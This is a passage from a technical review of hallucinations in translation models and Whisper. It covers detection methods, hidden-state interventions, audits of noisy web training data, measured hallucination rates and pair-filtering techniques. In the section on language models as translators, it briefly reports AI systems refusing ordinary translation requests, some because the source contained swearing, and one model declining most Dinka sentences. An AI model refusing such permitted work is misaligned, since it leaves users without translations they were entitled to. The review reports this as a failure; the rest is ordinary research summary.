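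| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | 83.0% | 13.9% | 93.5% | 31.0% |
| Source contribution | 84.9% | 12.5% | 98.7% | 67.4% |
| LaBSE | 91.7% | 25.9% | 98.5% | 70.3% |

Catching 106 of the 118 fully detached hallucinations would produce about 50 false alarms with source contribution and about 240 with plain probability.

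Source contribution did no better than probability when all kinds of hallucination were included. Its precision was 12.5%, only slightly above the 9.5% from flagging every translation. Dale and colleagues point out that the method averages over the whole output, so a translation only partly detached from its source can have a normal score.

The comparison may somewhat understate how well plain probability performs. Guerreiro and colleagues selected the translations with ten detection methods, including measures of the model's uncertainty, so the set probably contains unusually many correct translations with low probabilities.

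The two studies' results on source share may conflict because they used different methods, language pairs and sentences. Xu and colleagues measured it for altered English sentences, while Dale and colleagues used unaltered sentences from the same collection as the training data. This similarity to the training data probably also explains why plain probability worked so much better for Dale and colleagues. Xu and colleagues tested their detectors on kinds of text unlike the training data and found that faithful translations with rare words could have low probabilities and hallucinations made of common words could have high ones.

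Source contribution can also help to repair translations. Dale and colleagues generated ten alternative translations for each of 200 sentences by randomly switching off parts of the network, then chose the one with the highest source contribution. Of the original translations, 55% were hallucinations. Human annotators found that this method reduced the number of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, as did two other methods that used separate models to choose. The network could therefore often produce a better translation of a sentence on which it had hallucinated.

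Low source contribution is less consistently linked to hallucination in language models that translate from a prompt. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) reports the link in Tower, a model specialised for translation, but not in the general-purpose Llama 2. Low contribution was most useful for predicting outputs copied from the example translations in the prompt.

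### Problems that begin with the source words

The encoder may also cause hallucinations, and it probably caused some of those that remained after minimum risk training. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) tested this in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, using an English–German transformer trained on 4.5 million pairs. They froze the model and trained a small extra layer to predict the German words from the vectors at each stage of the encoder.

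The first stage is the embedding, the vector that a token has before the encoder takes the surrounding words into account. From the embeddings of transcribed talks, the added layer predicted 39.0% of the German words correctly, compared with 28.6% for the talk sentences on which the model hallucinated. After all six encoder layers, the figures were 43.4% and 31.5%, so most of the gap was already present at the embedding. In five other domains, the average gap was 15.2 percentage points at the embedding and 16.5 after the last layer.

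This suggests that many failures begin with words the model never learned to translate well, which is consistent with unknown tokens making translations worse.

However, the way Yan and colleagues identified hallucinations may exaggerate the gap. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the human reference, which was true of 34% of the film subtitles but only 6% of the legal sentences. Subtitle translations are often loose, so a good output can share few words with the reference. Yan and colleagues also used the references to score the added layer. An unusual reference could therefore both make a translation count as a hallucination and lower the layer's accuracy, even if the model had encoded the meaning of every word.

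They also argue that cross-attention is the part of the decoder most affected by hallucination. When they removed it from the last decoder layer, the accuracy gap between hallucinated and other sentences almost disappeared. But accuracy fell to about 5% for both groups, which left little room for a gap.

### Changing Whisper's attention heads

In speech recognition, researchers have also altered the network. Each attention layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. The decoder of Whisper large-v3 has 32 layers, each with 20 self-attention heads, which draw on the text generated so far.

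*Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short recordings of city noise. The model hallucinated text for 99.97% of them. More than half of these transcripts were just "so", but 8.5% were longer than five tokens.

The researchers then switched off heads by number and found that heads 1, 6 and 11 contributed most to hallucination. Switching off all three lowered the hallucination rate to 24.1%, but Whisper also made more mistakes on real speech. Keeping the heads and training only these three on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts worked better. It lowered the rate to 15.5% with hardly any increase in word errors, and reduced hallucinations longer than five tokens from 742 to 91.

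The "three heads" are three positions repeated in all 32 layers, or 96 of the 640 self-attention heads. The numbering within each layer is arbitrary, so head 1 may not have the same function in different layers. The heads' effects also did not simply add up. Switching off head 0 as well raised the hallucination rate from 24.1% to 28.9% and the word error rate on clear speech from 3.6% to 15.9%.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with training the whole decoder on the same audio. The resulting model hallucinated on only 0.01% of the noise recordings, but its word error rate on speech was 100%. The comparison shows the value of training only part of the network, but it doesn't establish that these heads were the right part. Testing that would require training three other heads.

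### Steering and projecting hidden states

Two studies from 2026 leave Whisper's weights alone and change its hidden states, the vectors that pass from layer to layer, while it is running. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* works on the encoder. The simplest version takes non-speech recordings, averages the hidden states for those that cause hallucinations and for those that don't, and subtracts the first average from the second. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector v to each hidden state h "steers" the model:

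$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

This had little effect on the large model. The researchers had more success with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a set of 10,240. They shifted the ten features that best predicted hallucination.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* changes the decoder's hidden states instead. It finds four directions in which the states for hallucinated and correctly empty transcripts differ most, then removes the part of each state that lies in those directions. With the directions as the rows of a matrix B, full-strength projection is

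$$\tilde h = h - (hB^{\top})B$$

One version does this for every recording. A "gated" version does it only when Whisper estimates at least a 5% chance that the recording contains no speech.

The table shows Whisper large-v3's hallucination rates on UrbanSound8K and its word error rates on LibriSpeech, before and after each change.

| Change | Hallucination rate | WER, test-clean | WER, test-other |
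|---|---|---|---|
| Three head positions switched off | 99.97% → 24.10% | 2.12% → 3.57% | 4.07% → 5.98% |
| Three head positions retrained | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% |
| Simple steering of the encoder | 95.98% → 90.21% | 2.11% → 4.11% | 4.02% → 6.73% |
| Sparse features, last encoder layer | 95.98% → 30.68% | 2.11% → 2.38% | 4.02% → 4.87% |
| Sparse features, two encoder layers | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% | 4.02% → 7.58% |
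| Projection, every recording | 76.08% → 0.87% | 4.06% → 12.95% | 5.87% → 13.13% |
| Projection, gated | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% |

The starting rates differ partly because *Calm-Whisper* counts any text, while the other two studies first apply versions of Whisper's own filter for silent audio. Comparisons within each study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

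Steering the last encoder layer with the sparse-feature method also made Chinese transcription much worse, which English word error rates don't show. The character error rate rose from 9.3% to 42.9% on one Chinese test set and from 10.5% to 39.3% on another. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder was not trained on Chinese speech.

Projection works largely by raising Whisper's estimate of the probability that a recording contains no speech, so it also rejects some real speech. It discarded 10.5% of the clear LibriSpeech clips when applied to every recording, and the gated version discarded 2.9%. A separate voice activity detector, which removes stretches without speech before transcription, rejected no LibriSpeech clips and prevented hallucination almost as well as gated projection. Whisper's average hallucination rate over three sets of non-speech audio was 5.2% with the detector and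 4.1% with gated projection.

### From internal states to training pairs

Whisper can write words for sounds that aren't speech even when its hidden states contain the information needed to tell them from speech. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the decoder's hidden states to distinguish speech from other sounds, focusing on sounds for which Whisper had written coherent words. From layer 10 to layer 28, the classifiers made no errors on the test recordings.

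The same study found a different mechanism for repetition loops. In a set of 102 problem recordings, replacing the output of one cross-attention layer with its output for a normal recording stopped 76% of the loops. Changing the self-attention layers had no measurable effect, although *Calm-Whisper* had reduced non-speech hallucinations by changing self-attention heads. Loops and words invented for noise may therefore need different fixes.

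Reducing an error by changing one part of a model does not show that the error began there. Separate changes to Whisper's encoder, to its decoder heads and to a late decoder layer all reduced its hallucinations on noise. Any of these changes could have interrupted a process that started elsewhere, just as a voice activity detector prevents hallucinations without changing the network.

Glazer and colleagues also skipped the last layers of the encoder, so the decoder received only partly processed audio. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", Whisper produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Qwen2-Audio, which combines Whisper's encoder with a large language model, produced "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, in three languages. The sentence probably comes from RAVDESS, a collection of recordings in which actors speak set lines with different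 emotions.

This is unusually direct evidence that a model falls back on its training data when the input is unclear. But the actors in RAVDESS do speak that sentence, so the model could have learned it from correctly matched pairs. To connect an internal pattern with mismatched pairs, researchers would have to train models on data that differ only in those pairs, as Raunak and colleagues did, and compare the models' hidden states or source contributions. None of the studies of internal behaviour described here made that comparison.

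## Audits of web data and observations of systems in use

Experiments with added noise show what mismatched pairs can do to a model, but the researchers choose the noise rate themselves. Others have read random samples of web pairs to estimate the rate in real collections. In separate studies, researchers run finished systems on ordinary text and recordings and count the ungrounded outputs.

### Reading web translations by hand

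Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix. They drew about 100 random pairs for each language they audited, and one volunteer labelled each pair. The labels were correct translation, incorrect translation (with both sides in the right language), wrong language on at least one side, and text that is not language, such as a string of symbols.

| | CCAligned | ParaCrawl | WikiMatrix |
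|---|---|---|---|
| Languages audited | 65 of 119 | 21 of 38 | 20 of 78 |
| Pairs read | 8,037 | 2,214 | 1,997 |
| Correct, average over languages | 29% | 76% | 24% |
| Incorrect translation, average over languages | 29% | 19% | 68% |
| Wrong language, average over languages | 9% | 3% | 6% |
| Not language, average over languages | 31% | 1% | 2% |
| Correct, average over pairs | 54% | 83% | 51% |
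| Incorrect translation, average over pairs | 32% | 15% | 47% |

The average over languages gives every collection the same weight, whatever its size, while the average over pairs weights each language by its size and so is closer to the mix a model would be trained on if all the audited data were used. By the second average, incorrect translations made up about a third of CCAligned and nearly half of WikiMatrix. By comparison, Raunak and colleagues had caused hallucinations by mismatching 12% of their training pairs.

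These are rough estimates. The researchers focused on the smallest languages and those for which they could find a speaker, so the samples probably contain a higher share of bad pairs than the full collections. But they also told volunteers to forgive translation mistakes if most of the meaning came across. Volunteers who did not know a language used dictionaries and web searches. Kreutzer and colleagues compared such labels with a proficient speaker's for ten CCAligned languages. The labels agreed on whether a pair was correct 79% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for Turkish.

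The 83% for ParaCrawl is far above the 23% that Khayrallah and Koehn accepted in their raw sample. Most of the difference probably comes from filtering, because the audited version had passed through Bicleaner, a tool that removes noisy pairs. The languages and the strictness of the checkers also differed.

Smaller collections tended to be worse. The rank correlation between a language's number of pairs and its share of correct pairs was 0.53 in CCAligned, 0.49 in WikiMatrix and 0.43 in ParaCrawl. The volunteers found no correct pairs for seven of the languages in CCAligned. Some large collections were also poor. Only 5% of the sampled Javanese pairs and 13% of the sampled Tagalog pairs in CCAligned were correct, although each language had over a million pairs.

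### Pairs that match in form but not in fact

Many of the bad pairs in WikiMatrix look like translations. Wikipedia articles on the same subject in two languages are often written independently, so software that searches them for similar sentences finds some that have the same structure but report different facts. In one pair, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK and the Dutch one names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. In another, one sentence gives the date 24 March 2018 and the other gives 14 November 2018.

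A model trained on such pairs learns to keep the pattern of a sentence while changing its names and numbers. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that this could lead to false but believable translations, but they did not test this by training a model on the pairs. The noise experiments don't settle the question either, since most of them used targets unrelated to the source.

The audit also found source sentences paired with untranslated copies, the kind of noise that did the most harm in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiment. JW300, a collection of translations from the website jw.org, has 48 language codes for sign languages, but the text under them is in written languages, mostly English or Spanish. In the set labelled as English and Zambian Sign Language, each English sentence is paired with a copy of itself. The mislabelling probably happened because the web pages contained videos with sign language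 interpretation.

To see whether bad pairs affect translation, the researchers looked at a multilingual model trained on CCAligned, WikiMatrix and similar data. Across 21 languages, the share of correct pairs had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the model's score on translation into English. The correlation was 0.66 for the number of pairs and 0.73 for the estimated number of correct pairs.

This is weak evidence for an effect of quality alone, because languages with few pairs also tend to have bad ones. If size and quality were correlated at 0.5 among these 21 languages, roughly as in the full audits of the two collections, the partial correlation between quality and score, controlling for size, would be only about 0.17.

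### Subtitles, captions and headlines

For speech recognition, Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, collected some 322,000 clips of Swiss public television with professional subtitles. An automatic filter rejected 17.8% of them. It rejected about 8% of all the clips because they were silent for more than half their length, and another 0.7% because their text was not spoken, such as credits and music cues. The filter recorded only one reason for each rejected clip, so the 0.7% may leave out some credits that were counted as silence.

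A mostly silent clip can still have a correct transcript, so 8% is only an upper limit for this kind of mismatch. But even a few mismatched pairs could matter if they make up much of the training audio that contains little speech. Professional subtitles are also likely to be cleaner than those on the wider web.

Mismatches are common in other tasks as well. Kang and Hashimoto found them in 35% of news headlines, and Yu and colleagues estimated that 17% to 20% of the objects named in image captions were mismatched. These percentages can't be compared directly with those for translation, because the translation audit counted whole pairs rather than headlines or objects.

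### How often translation systems hallucinate

Hallucinations are so rare in good systems for major languages that researchers have to search for them. Guerreiro and colleagues trained a German–English model on two-thirds of a collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs, had it translate 1.3 million clean sentences from the remaining third, and selected 3,415 suspect translations for professional translators to label.

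Even among the suspicious translations that the translators checked, 60% were correct, 31% had ordinary errors and 9% were hallucinations. The 9% applies only to this group, but the 294 hallucinations imply a minimum overall rate of about one in 4,400 sentences. The true rate must be higher, since the translators saw only a sample of the suspicious output.

The 118 fully detached translations contained only 44 different sentences. One of the dataset's recurring outputs, "The staff were very friendly and helpful", reads like a line from a hotel review. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, counted it 104 times in the 380 examples they took from the dataset. They thought the data looked artificial, although the outputs came from a working model.

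Only four of the 44 sentences were exact copies of targets in the training data. The others contained long passages that appeared often in that data. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that such outputs come from the training data but often recombine parts of it. In the experiment by Raunak and colleagues, by contrast, most hallucinations under repeated noise were word-for-word copies. Ordinary training data repeats phrases more often than whole sentences, which may explain the difference.

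Hallucination rates are much higher for languages with little training data. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues used M2M-100, which was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web, to translate unaltered Wikipedia text between English and 32 other languages. They counted a translation as a hallucination if the source contributed unusually little to it, or if it repeated a phrase far more often than the source did. The table gives the average rate across translation directions, with the median in brackets.

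| Model | Little training data | Medium | Plenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 15.2% (2.9%) | 0.25% (0.05%) | 0.025% (0%) |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 12.5% (1.4%) | 0.11% (0%) | 0.01% (0%) |
| M2M-100, 12 billion | 11.2% (2.2%) | 0.03% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| SMaLL100, 330 million | 2.4% (0.6%) | 0.06% (0.02%) | 0.005% (0%) |

The medians are far below the averages because a few directions failed very often. The highest rates were between languages other than English, where the middle-sized model hallucinated on nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu. Hallucinations were also more common when translating out of English than into it, with rates of 6.2% and 1.8% for the smallest M2M-100 model.

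The automatic test probably misses milder cases. Dale and colleagues found that source contribution detects fully detached translations well but partly detached ones poorly. A translation that swaps one prime minister for another would almost certainly pass the test.

Medical text was no more likely than Wikipedia text to lead to ungrounded output. In the languages with little data, the largest M2M-100 model's rate was 0.6% on medical sentences and 1.0% on Wikipedia sentences for the same translation directions. Wang and Sennrich's medical translator failed on a third of sentences from other fields, but it was trained only on medical text, while M2M-100 was trained on text about almost every subject. Training on broad web data therefore seems to make unfamiliar subjects much less risky, even though the data includes bad pairs.

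### What the rates say about bad pairs

Languages with little data have both the worst pairs and the most hallucinations, but the shortage of data alone could produce that pattern. The translation model SMaLL100 learned to imitate the largest M2M-100 model from at most 100,000 of the original training pairs for each translation direction. It hallucinated about a fifth as often as that model for languages with little data.

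SMaLL100's training pairs came from no cleaner a source than its teacher's, so the noise rate alone cannot explain the teacher's failures. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The equal sampling kept the major languages from dominating, and the decoder had three layers instead of twelve, which may have made it rely more on the encoder. Learning from the teacher's output might also have removed some of the noise. The study did not test these changes separately, and less hallucination did not always mean better translation.

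Another result points more directly to the training data. When one M2M-100 model hallucinated, the researchers tried others from the same family as replacements. These corrected repetitive loops more often than translations detached from the source. Models trained on the same data would be expected to fall back on the same sentences, which could explain the difference. Models from outside the family, especially NLLB, were better replacements. But the M2M-100 models also share a design, so this evidence too is only suggestive.

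The clearest link between web data and hallucinations involves toxic language. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained words from a list of toxic terms. The same toxic sentences appeared for several unrelated sources and in models of different sizes. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues searched the web data used to train the models and found targets that matched these outputs exactly. SMaLL100 had learned some of these outputs from its teacher model.

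Kreutzer and colleagues had found a likely source of such text in CCAligned, where over 10% of the sampled pairs were pornographic in 11 of the languages they audited. Sites may use automatic translation to publish these pages in dozens of languages, which would make the sentences both frequent and badly matched across languages. This explanation is a guess, but the exact matches leave little doubt that the models learned the sentences from their training data.

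### Language models as translators

Many people now translate with general-purpose language models, which learn mainly from monolingual text and make different errors from dedicated translation models such as M2M-100. In tests from March 2023, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found that ChatGPT's hallucinations often consisted of text in the wrong language, extra text or a failed attempt to translate. None repeated characters the way M2M-100's did, and asking again usually produced a proper translation.

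Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation company, describe similar errors in later systems. Some outputs begin with a phrase such as "Certainly!" before the translation. Others explain translation choices. For example, a model asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese added that a fraction needs no translation. A few are refusals, for example because the source contains swearing. Mismatched translation pairs are unlikely to have caused any of these errors, since the added text is typical of a chat assistant.

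Small additions are more worrying because readers cannot spot them. A Dutch translation changed "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" in the English source to North Korea's programme. The addition may be correct, but the source does not name the country. An Italian translation added "breathtaking" to a description of a sea view.

Automatic tools do not reliably detect additions of this size. Vasileva and Sim tested two on 197 English–Italian translations, 22 of which had added text. A model trained to estimate translation quality found four of the 22. A tool that looks for two or more consecutive words without a counterpart in the source found 17, but also raised 59 false alarms. The five additions it missed were single words.

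A few of the false alarms were good translations. A translator may write "New South Wales" where the English has "NSW", because an Italian reader might not know the abbreviation. The full name adds no meaning, but a strict comparison of source and target would count the extra words as an invention. This is a problem for any count of ungrounded words, including the broad scheme used by Zhou and colleagues.

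Translation systems still produce complete fabrications in languages with very little text. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested five language models and two dedicated translation services on 2,100 sentences, mostly about the COVID-19 pandemic, in about three dozen languages. The language models were GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. All five did well in major languages. Most failures were in the African languages Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde.

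Some failures were easy to notice. Claude declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, and Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences it was asked to translate into Kanuri. GPT-5.4 wrote Sorani Kurdish when asked for Kurmanji, which uses a different script.

Other translations were fluent but made up. GPT-4o translated a Fulfulde phrase meaning "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." Gemini turned a Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama into a statement about the Panama Papers and the hidden wealth of the rich. A Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap was translated as an instruction to kill people. In the medical conversations, hallucinated text often filled the whole set.

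In the study by Bansal and colleagues, four people rated samples of the English output. They found critical errors in 38% to 60% of 42 sentences that Gemini translated from Dinka. Critical errors include inventions, misleading mistranslations and output in the wrong language, and the study did not count hallucinations separately. The rate was about 7% for Lingala and Eritrean Tigrinya, which have more data than Dinka, and at most 2.4% for Hindi.

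A shortage of training text is a simpler explanation for these results than bad pairs. In the Panama example, the model apparently recognised one name and wrote something that often appears with it. The many religious phrases might have a similar origin, since scripture makes up much of the published text in some small languages. The study is a limited guide to current systems because several of the models were small, cheap versions, and the researchers had turned off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5.4 models. They also checked only the language models for hallucinations, so the study does not compare them with Google's or Microsoft's services on that point.

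### Whisper on recordings of people

The best-known measurement for speech comes from a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank. This collection of interviews includes people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Zolkepli reports that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these hallucinations were harmful. The harmful ones described violence, invented associations between people or things, or implied a false authority.

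That is roughly 130 transcripts with invented text, about 50 of them harmful. The rate was higher for speakers who paused longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia. The 1% average therefore understates the risk for some of the people who might most need an accurate record of, for example, a medical appointment.

The effect of pauses fits the idea that Whisper learned to write text for silence, but doesn't prove it. People who pause a lot may also speak less clearly, and unclear speech can also cause hallucinations. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) provides a partial check by adapting Whisper to write exactly what a speaker says, with accurate timings. The adapted model produced no harmful hallucinations on the AphasiaBank recordings where Koenecke and colleagues had identified problems, though it fell into repetitive loops on ten of them.

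So the recordings did not make the invented text inevitable. But a test on recordings chosen because another model failed on them is biased towards the new model, which might fail on different recordings.

The rate also depends on the length of each recording. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman described the death of her mother, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much." If each clip has a 1% chance of a hallucination, a conversation of 29 clips has a 25% chance of at least one. The 1% rate for clips and the 25% rate for conversations may therefore be closer than they seem, although they concern different languages and the second comes from only 16 conversations.

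Sounds without speech cause hallucinations far more often. Whisper large-v3 produced words for 40.3% of the 301,317 such files that Barański and colleagues collected. It produced 41,231 different texts, but the 1,270 that occurred more than once made up two-thirds of all hallucinations.

The kind of sound had little influence on the text. When the researchers cut or repeated 200 of the files to a new length, Whisper repeated the original text in fewer than a third of the cases where it wrote anything. Length mattered more, with Whisper hallucinating on 52% of one-second clips, 12% of ten-second clips and 62% of thirty-second clips. For the one-second and thirty-second clips, about 85% of the texts were among its 30 most common. Whisper seems to have a small stock of default phrases that it uses when the audio contains nothing to transcribe.

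### From a stock phrase to its source

Those phrases look like video subtitles, and many writers have inferred that Whisper learned them from badly matched YouTube transcripts. OpenAI has not published the training data, so outsiders cannot check this. The inference is stronger for some phrases than for others.

"Thanks for watching" is better evidence of video training data than "thank you", the most common ungrounded output, because people say "thank you" everywhere. Barański and colleagues scored each phrase with a simple language model trained on Wikipedia, which rated "thank you" at least 60 times as likely as "thanks for watching". Whisper produced "thank you" only 2.4 times as often. Wikipedia is not a good sample of speech, but a gap that large suggests that videos strongly influenced which phrases Whisper tends to produce.

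It is still unclear whether the audio and transcripts were mismatched. People who make videos often say "thanks for watching" just before music plays. A recogniser could learn the phrase from correct transcripts and then produce it whenever the audio resembles the end of a video. Wang and Sennrich's translator produced warnings from medicine leaflets in much the same way.

Subtitle credits are much stronger evidence of mismatched pairs than sign-offs, because hardly anyone reads a credit aloud. When Whisper writes that the amara.org community made the subtitles, it must have learned the line from transcripts that contained words absent from the audio. Credits are also far less common than sign-offs. The amara.org line made up 0.46% of the hallucinations.

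When Barański and colleagues added silence to recordings of speech, 17% of the transcripts contained hallucinations, and two-thirds of those included a stock phrase. When they added other sounds, 21% contained hallucinations, but only about a fifth of those included a stock phrase, and most of the rest were loops. This difference supports the same explanation, that silent segments in the training data often came with sign-offs and credits.

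A subtitle credit in the output can point to a particular source of training data. Akeret reports that another research group played Whisper the title music of a programme from SRF, Switzerland's German-language public broadcaster. Whisper wrote "Untertitel von SWISS TXT" ("Subtitles by SWISS TXT"), naming the company that subtitles SRF's programmes. Akeret calls this strong circumstantial evidence that Whisper's training data included Swiss public television.

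The name is so specific that Whisper's training data must have included it. But the programmes could have reached the dataset through copies on YouTube, and one credit doesn't show how many hours were included. Whisper produced the credit when it was given this broadcaster's own title music, so it may have learned to connect the two. If it had produced the credit for any music, that would show only that the credit was common in German subtitles.

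Models can also inherit phrases from other models. Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper learned from transcripts that Whisper generated, and Zolkepli warns that a defect in Whisper spreads to models trained on its output. If one of them outputs a phrase thanking viewers for watching, the phrase may have come from Whisper rather than from a subtitle file, just as SMaLL100's toxic sentences came from its teacher model.

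Tracing hallucinated words to the training data also does not necessarily explain why the model produces them. Akeret fine-tuned Whisper on Swiss subtitles with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the first seven runs, the model improved for a while and then began to hallucinate and loop. In the eighth, Akeret cut the strength of the additional weights to a tenth, and the problem disappeared even though the subtitles were the same.

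Akeret blames the earlier setting for damaging Whisper's ability to stop. The eighth run also used larger batches, altered audio and other safeguards, so the change in setting may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the same pairs led to hallucinations under one training recipe and not under another. The result applies only to recordings of speech, and Akeret had already removed mostly silent clips and subtitle credits, the pairs most likely to make a recogniser write text for silence.

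## Trials of data filtering in text, speech and images

The most direct remedy for mismatched pairs is to remove them before training. A filter scores each pair and discards those that score badly. In speech recognition, filtering has clearly improved average accuracy. In translation and image description, filters remove obvious mismatches but miss many partial ones. Few trials counted hallucinations by models trained on the filtered data, so most of the evidence about ungrounded output is indirect.

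### How filters score a pair

Filters that follow fixed rules take the least computation. In translation, they typically reject a pair if one sentence is much longer than the other or if either is in the wrong language. The language check also catches untranslated copies, which did more harm than any other type of noise in Khayrallah and Koehn's experiment.

Speech data needs different filtering rules. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (SII-OpenMOSS Team, 2026), which describes a speech generator, lists several for recordings transcribed by a speech recogniser. The team discards a transcript if any phrase occurs more than six times in a row, or if tags for music and other sounds make up over 80% of the text. They keep a clip only if the language identified from the audio matches the language identified from the text. They also calculate the number of transcribed characters per second of audio.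 A very low rate suggests that most of the clip is silence or noise, and a very high one suggests that the recogniser added words that were not spoken.

Such rules ignore meaning. If "thanks for watching" is paired with 1.5 seconds of noise, the rate is about 13 characters per second, which is normal for English speech.

Embedding filters compare meanings. A model such as LASER turns the source and the target into vectors u and v, and the filter calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

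$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP turns an image and its text into vectors that can be compared in this way, and LAION-5B dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28.

Dual conditional cross-entropy, which Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt introduced in 2018, uses two translation models trained on clean pairs. Model A translates from the source language to the target language, and model B translates in the opposite direction. The filter calculates how badly A predicts the target from the source, averaged over the target's tokens:

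$$H_A(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log P_A(y_k \mid y_{<k},\, x)$$

It calculates H_B(x | y) in the same way and combines the two:

$$s(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\,\bigl|H_A(y \mid x) - H_B(x \mid y)\bigr| \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(H_A(y \mid x) + H_B(x \mid y)\bigr)\right)$$

The score lies between 0 and 1. It is high only if the pair has a low cross-entropy under both models and the two values are close. For cross-entropies of 1.5 and 1.7, the difference (0.2) and the average (1.6) add up to 1.8, so the score is exp(−1.8), or about 0.165.

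The difference term helps filter out stock sentences. A common phrase is fairly easy to predict from any source, but nobody could reconstruct an unrelated source from it. If the cross-entropies are 3 and 7, the average alone would give a score of 0.0067, and the difference of 4 lowers it to 0.0001.

Partial mismatches are harder to detect because the score averages over the whole sentence. Suppose one wrong name in an otherwise correct 20-token pair raises the loss on that token from 0.5 to 8 in each direction. Both averages rise by 0.375, and the score falls from 0.165 to 0.114. A correct but slightly freer translation with cross-entropies of 1.9 and 2.1 would score 0.111, so any threshold that keeps it would also keep the pair with the wrong name.

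Quality-estimation models, including some versions of COMET, learn from human ratings of translations to predict the rating of a new pair of source text and translation. They can learn that a wrong name matters more than a freely translated phrase, but they still give the whole pair a single score.

In speech, the usual method is to run a recogniser on the audio and calculate the word or character error rate between its transcript and the label, the text that came with the recording. A high rate means the label is wrong or the recogniser failed, but the rate doesn't show which.

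### Mismatches that translation filters miss

Researchers usually create misaligned pairs for experiments by random shuffling, which pairs sentences that have almost nothing in common. Meng and colleagues wanted noise closer to that of ParaCrawl. In one ParaCrawl pair, the English sentence advertises a comparison of flight prices from over 400 airlines, and the German sentence advertises cheap flights from Zurich with the best European low-cost carriers. Both concern the same website and destination, so they are similar in meaning but not translations of each other.

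To imitate such pairs, they took a correct pair and replaced its target sentence with another from a large pool. They first narrowed the pool to sentences of suitable length and word overlap with the correct translation, then chose the one that LASER, or in a second version COMET, scored as closest in meaning to the source. The substitutes are therefore real, fluent sentences that share part of the source's meaning.

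Human raters gave the simulated pairs 2.6 (LASER) and 2.7 (COMET) out of 5 for shared meaning. Real misaligned pairs had scored 3.1 and shuffled pairs 1.2. The simulation is therefore much closer to real noise than shuffling is, though it is probably still a little easier to detect.

Meng and colleagues mixed 2,000 correct German–English pairs with 2,000 misaligned ones and used four filters to mark the worse half as noise: LASER, COMET, Bicleaner and one built on the multilingual language model XLM-R. On shuffled pairs, LASER did best, with 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On both kinds of simulated misalignment, all four filters did little better than guessing.

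Even 76% accuracy is not very good. Because the filter rejected exactly half of the pairs, it made equal numbers of each error, accepting about 480 shuffled pairs and rejecting about 480 correct ones. At the same error rate, filtering a collection with 12% mismatched pairs would lower the noise to about 4% but discard about a quarter of the good pairs. A filter that does no better than chance discards good and bad pairs at the same rate, so the collection shrinks without becoming cleaner.

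The test was biased against LASER and COMET because the researchers had used them to choose the most convincing substitutes, so both were bound to do badly. But Bicleaner and XLM-R were not used in the selection, and they failed too. Real collections are also built in a similar way. LASER has already scored the misaligned pairs in CCAligned and WikiMatrix as similar, so running it again is unlikely to remove them.

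Meng and colleagues tested the effect on translation by replacing part of a clean collection of 5.8 million German–English pairs with noise and training a model on the result, with and without filtering. The last column shows the score after perfect filtering, which leaves only the clean pairs.

| Noise in the training data | BLEU, no filter | BLEU, LASER filter | BLEU, COMET filter | BLEU, perfect filter |
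|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned (chosen by LASER), 30% | 31.7 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 32.7 |
| Misaligned (chosen by LASER), 50% | 30.5 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 32.0 |
| Misaligned (chosen by COMET), 30% | 32.0 | 32.6 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| Misaligned (chosen by COMET), 50% | 30.0 | 30.2 | 29.6 | 32.0 |
| Raw web text, 30% | 31.5 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 32.7 |
| Raw web text, 50% | 29.6 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 32.0 |

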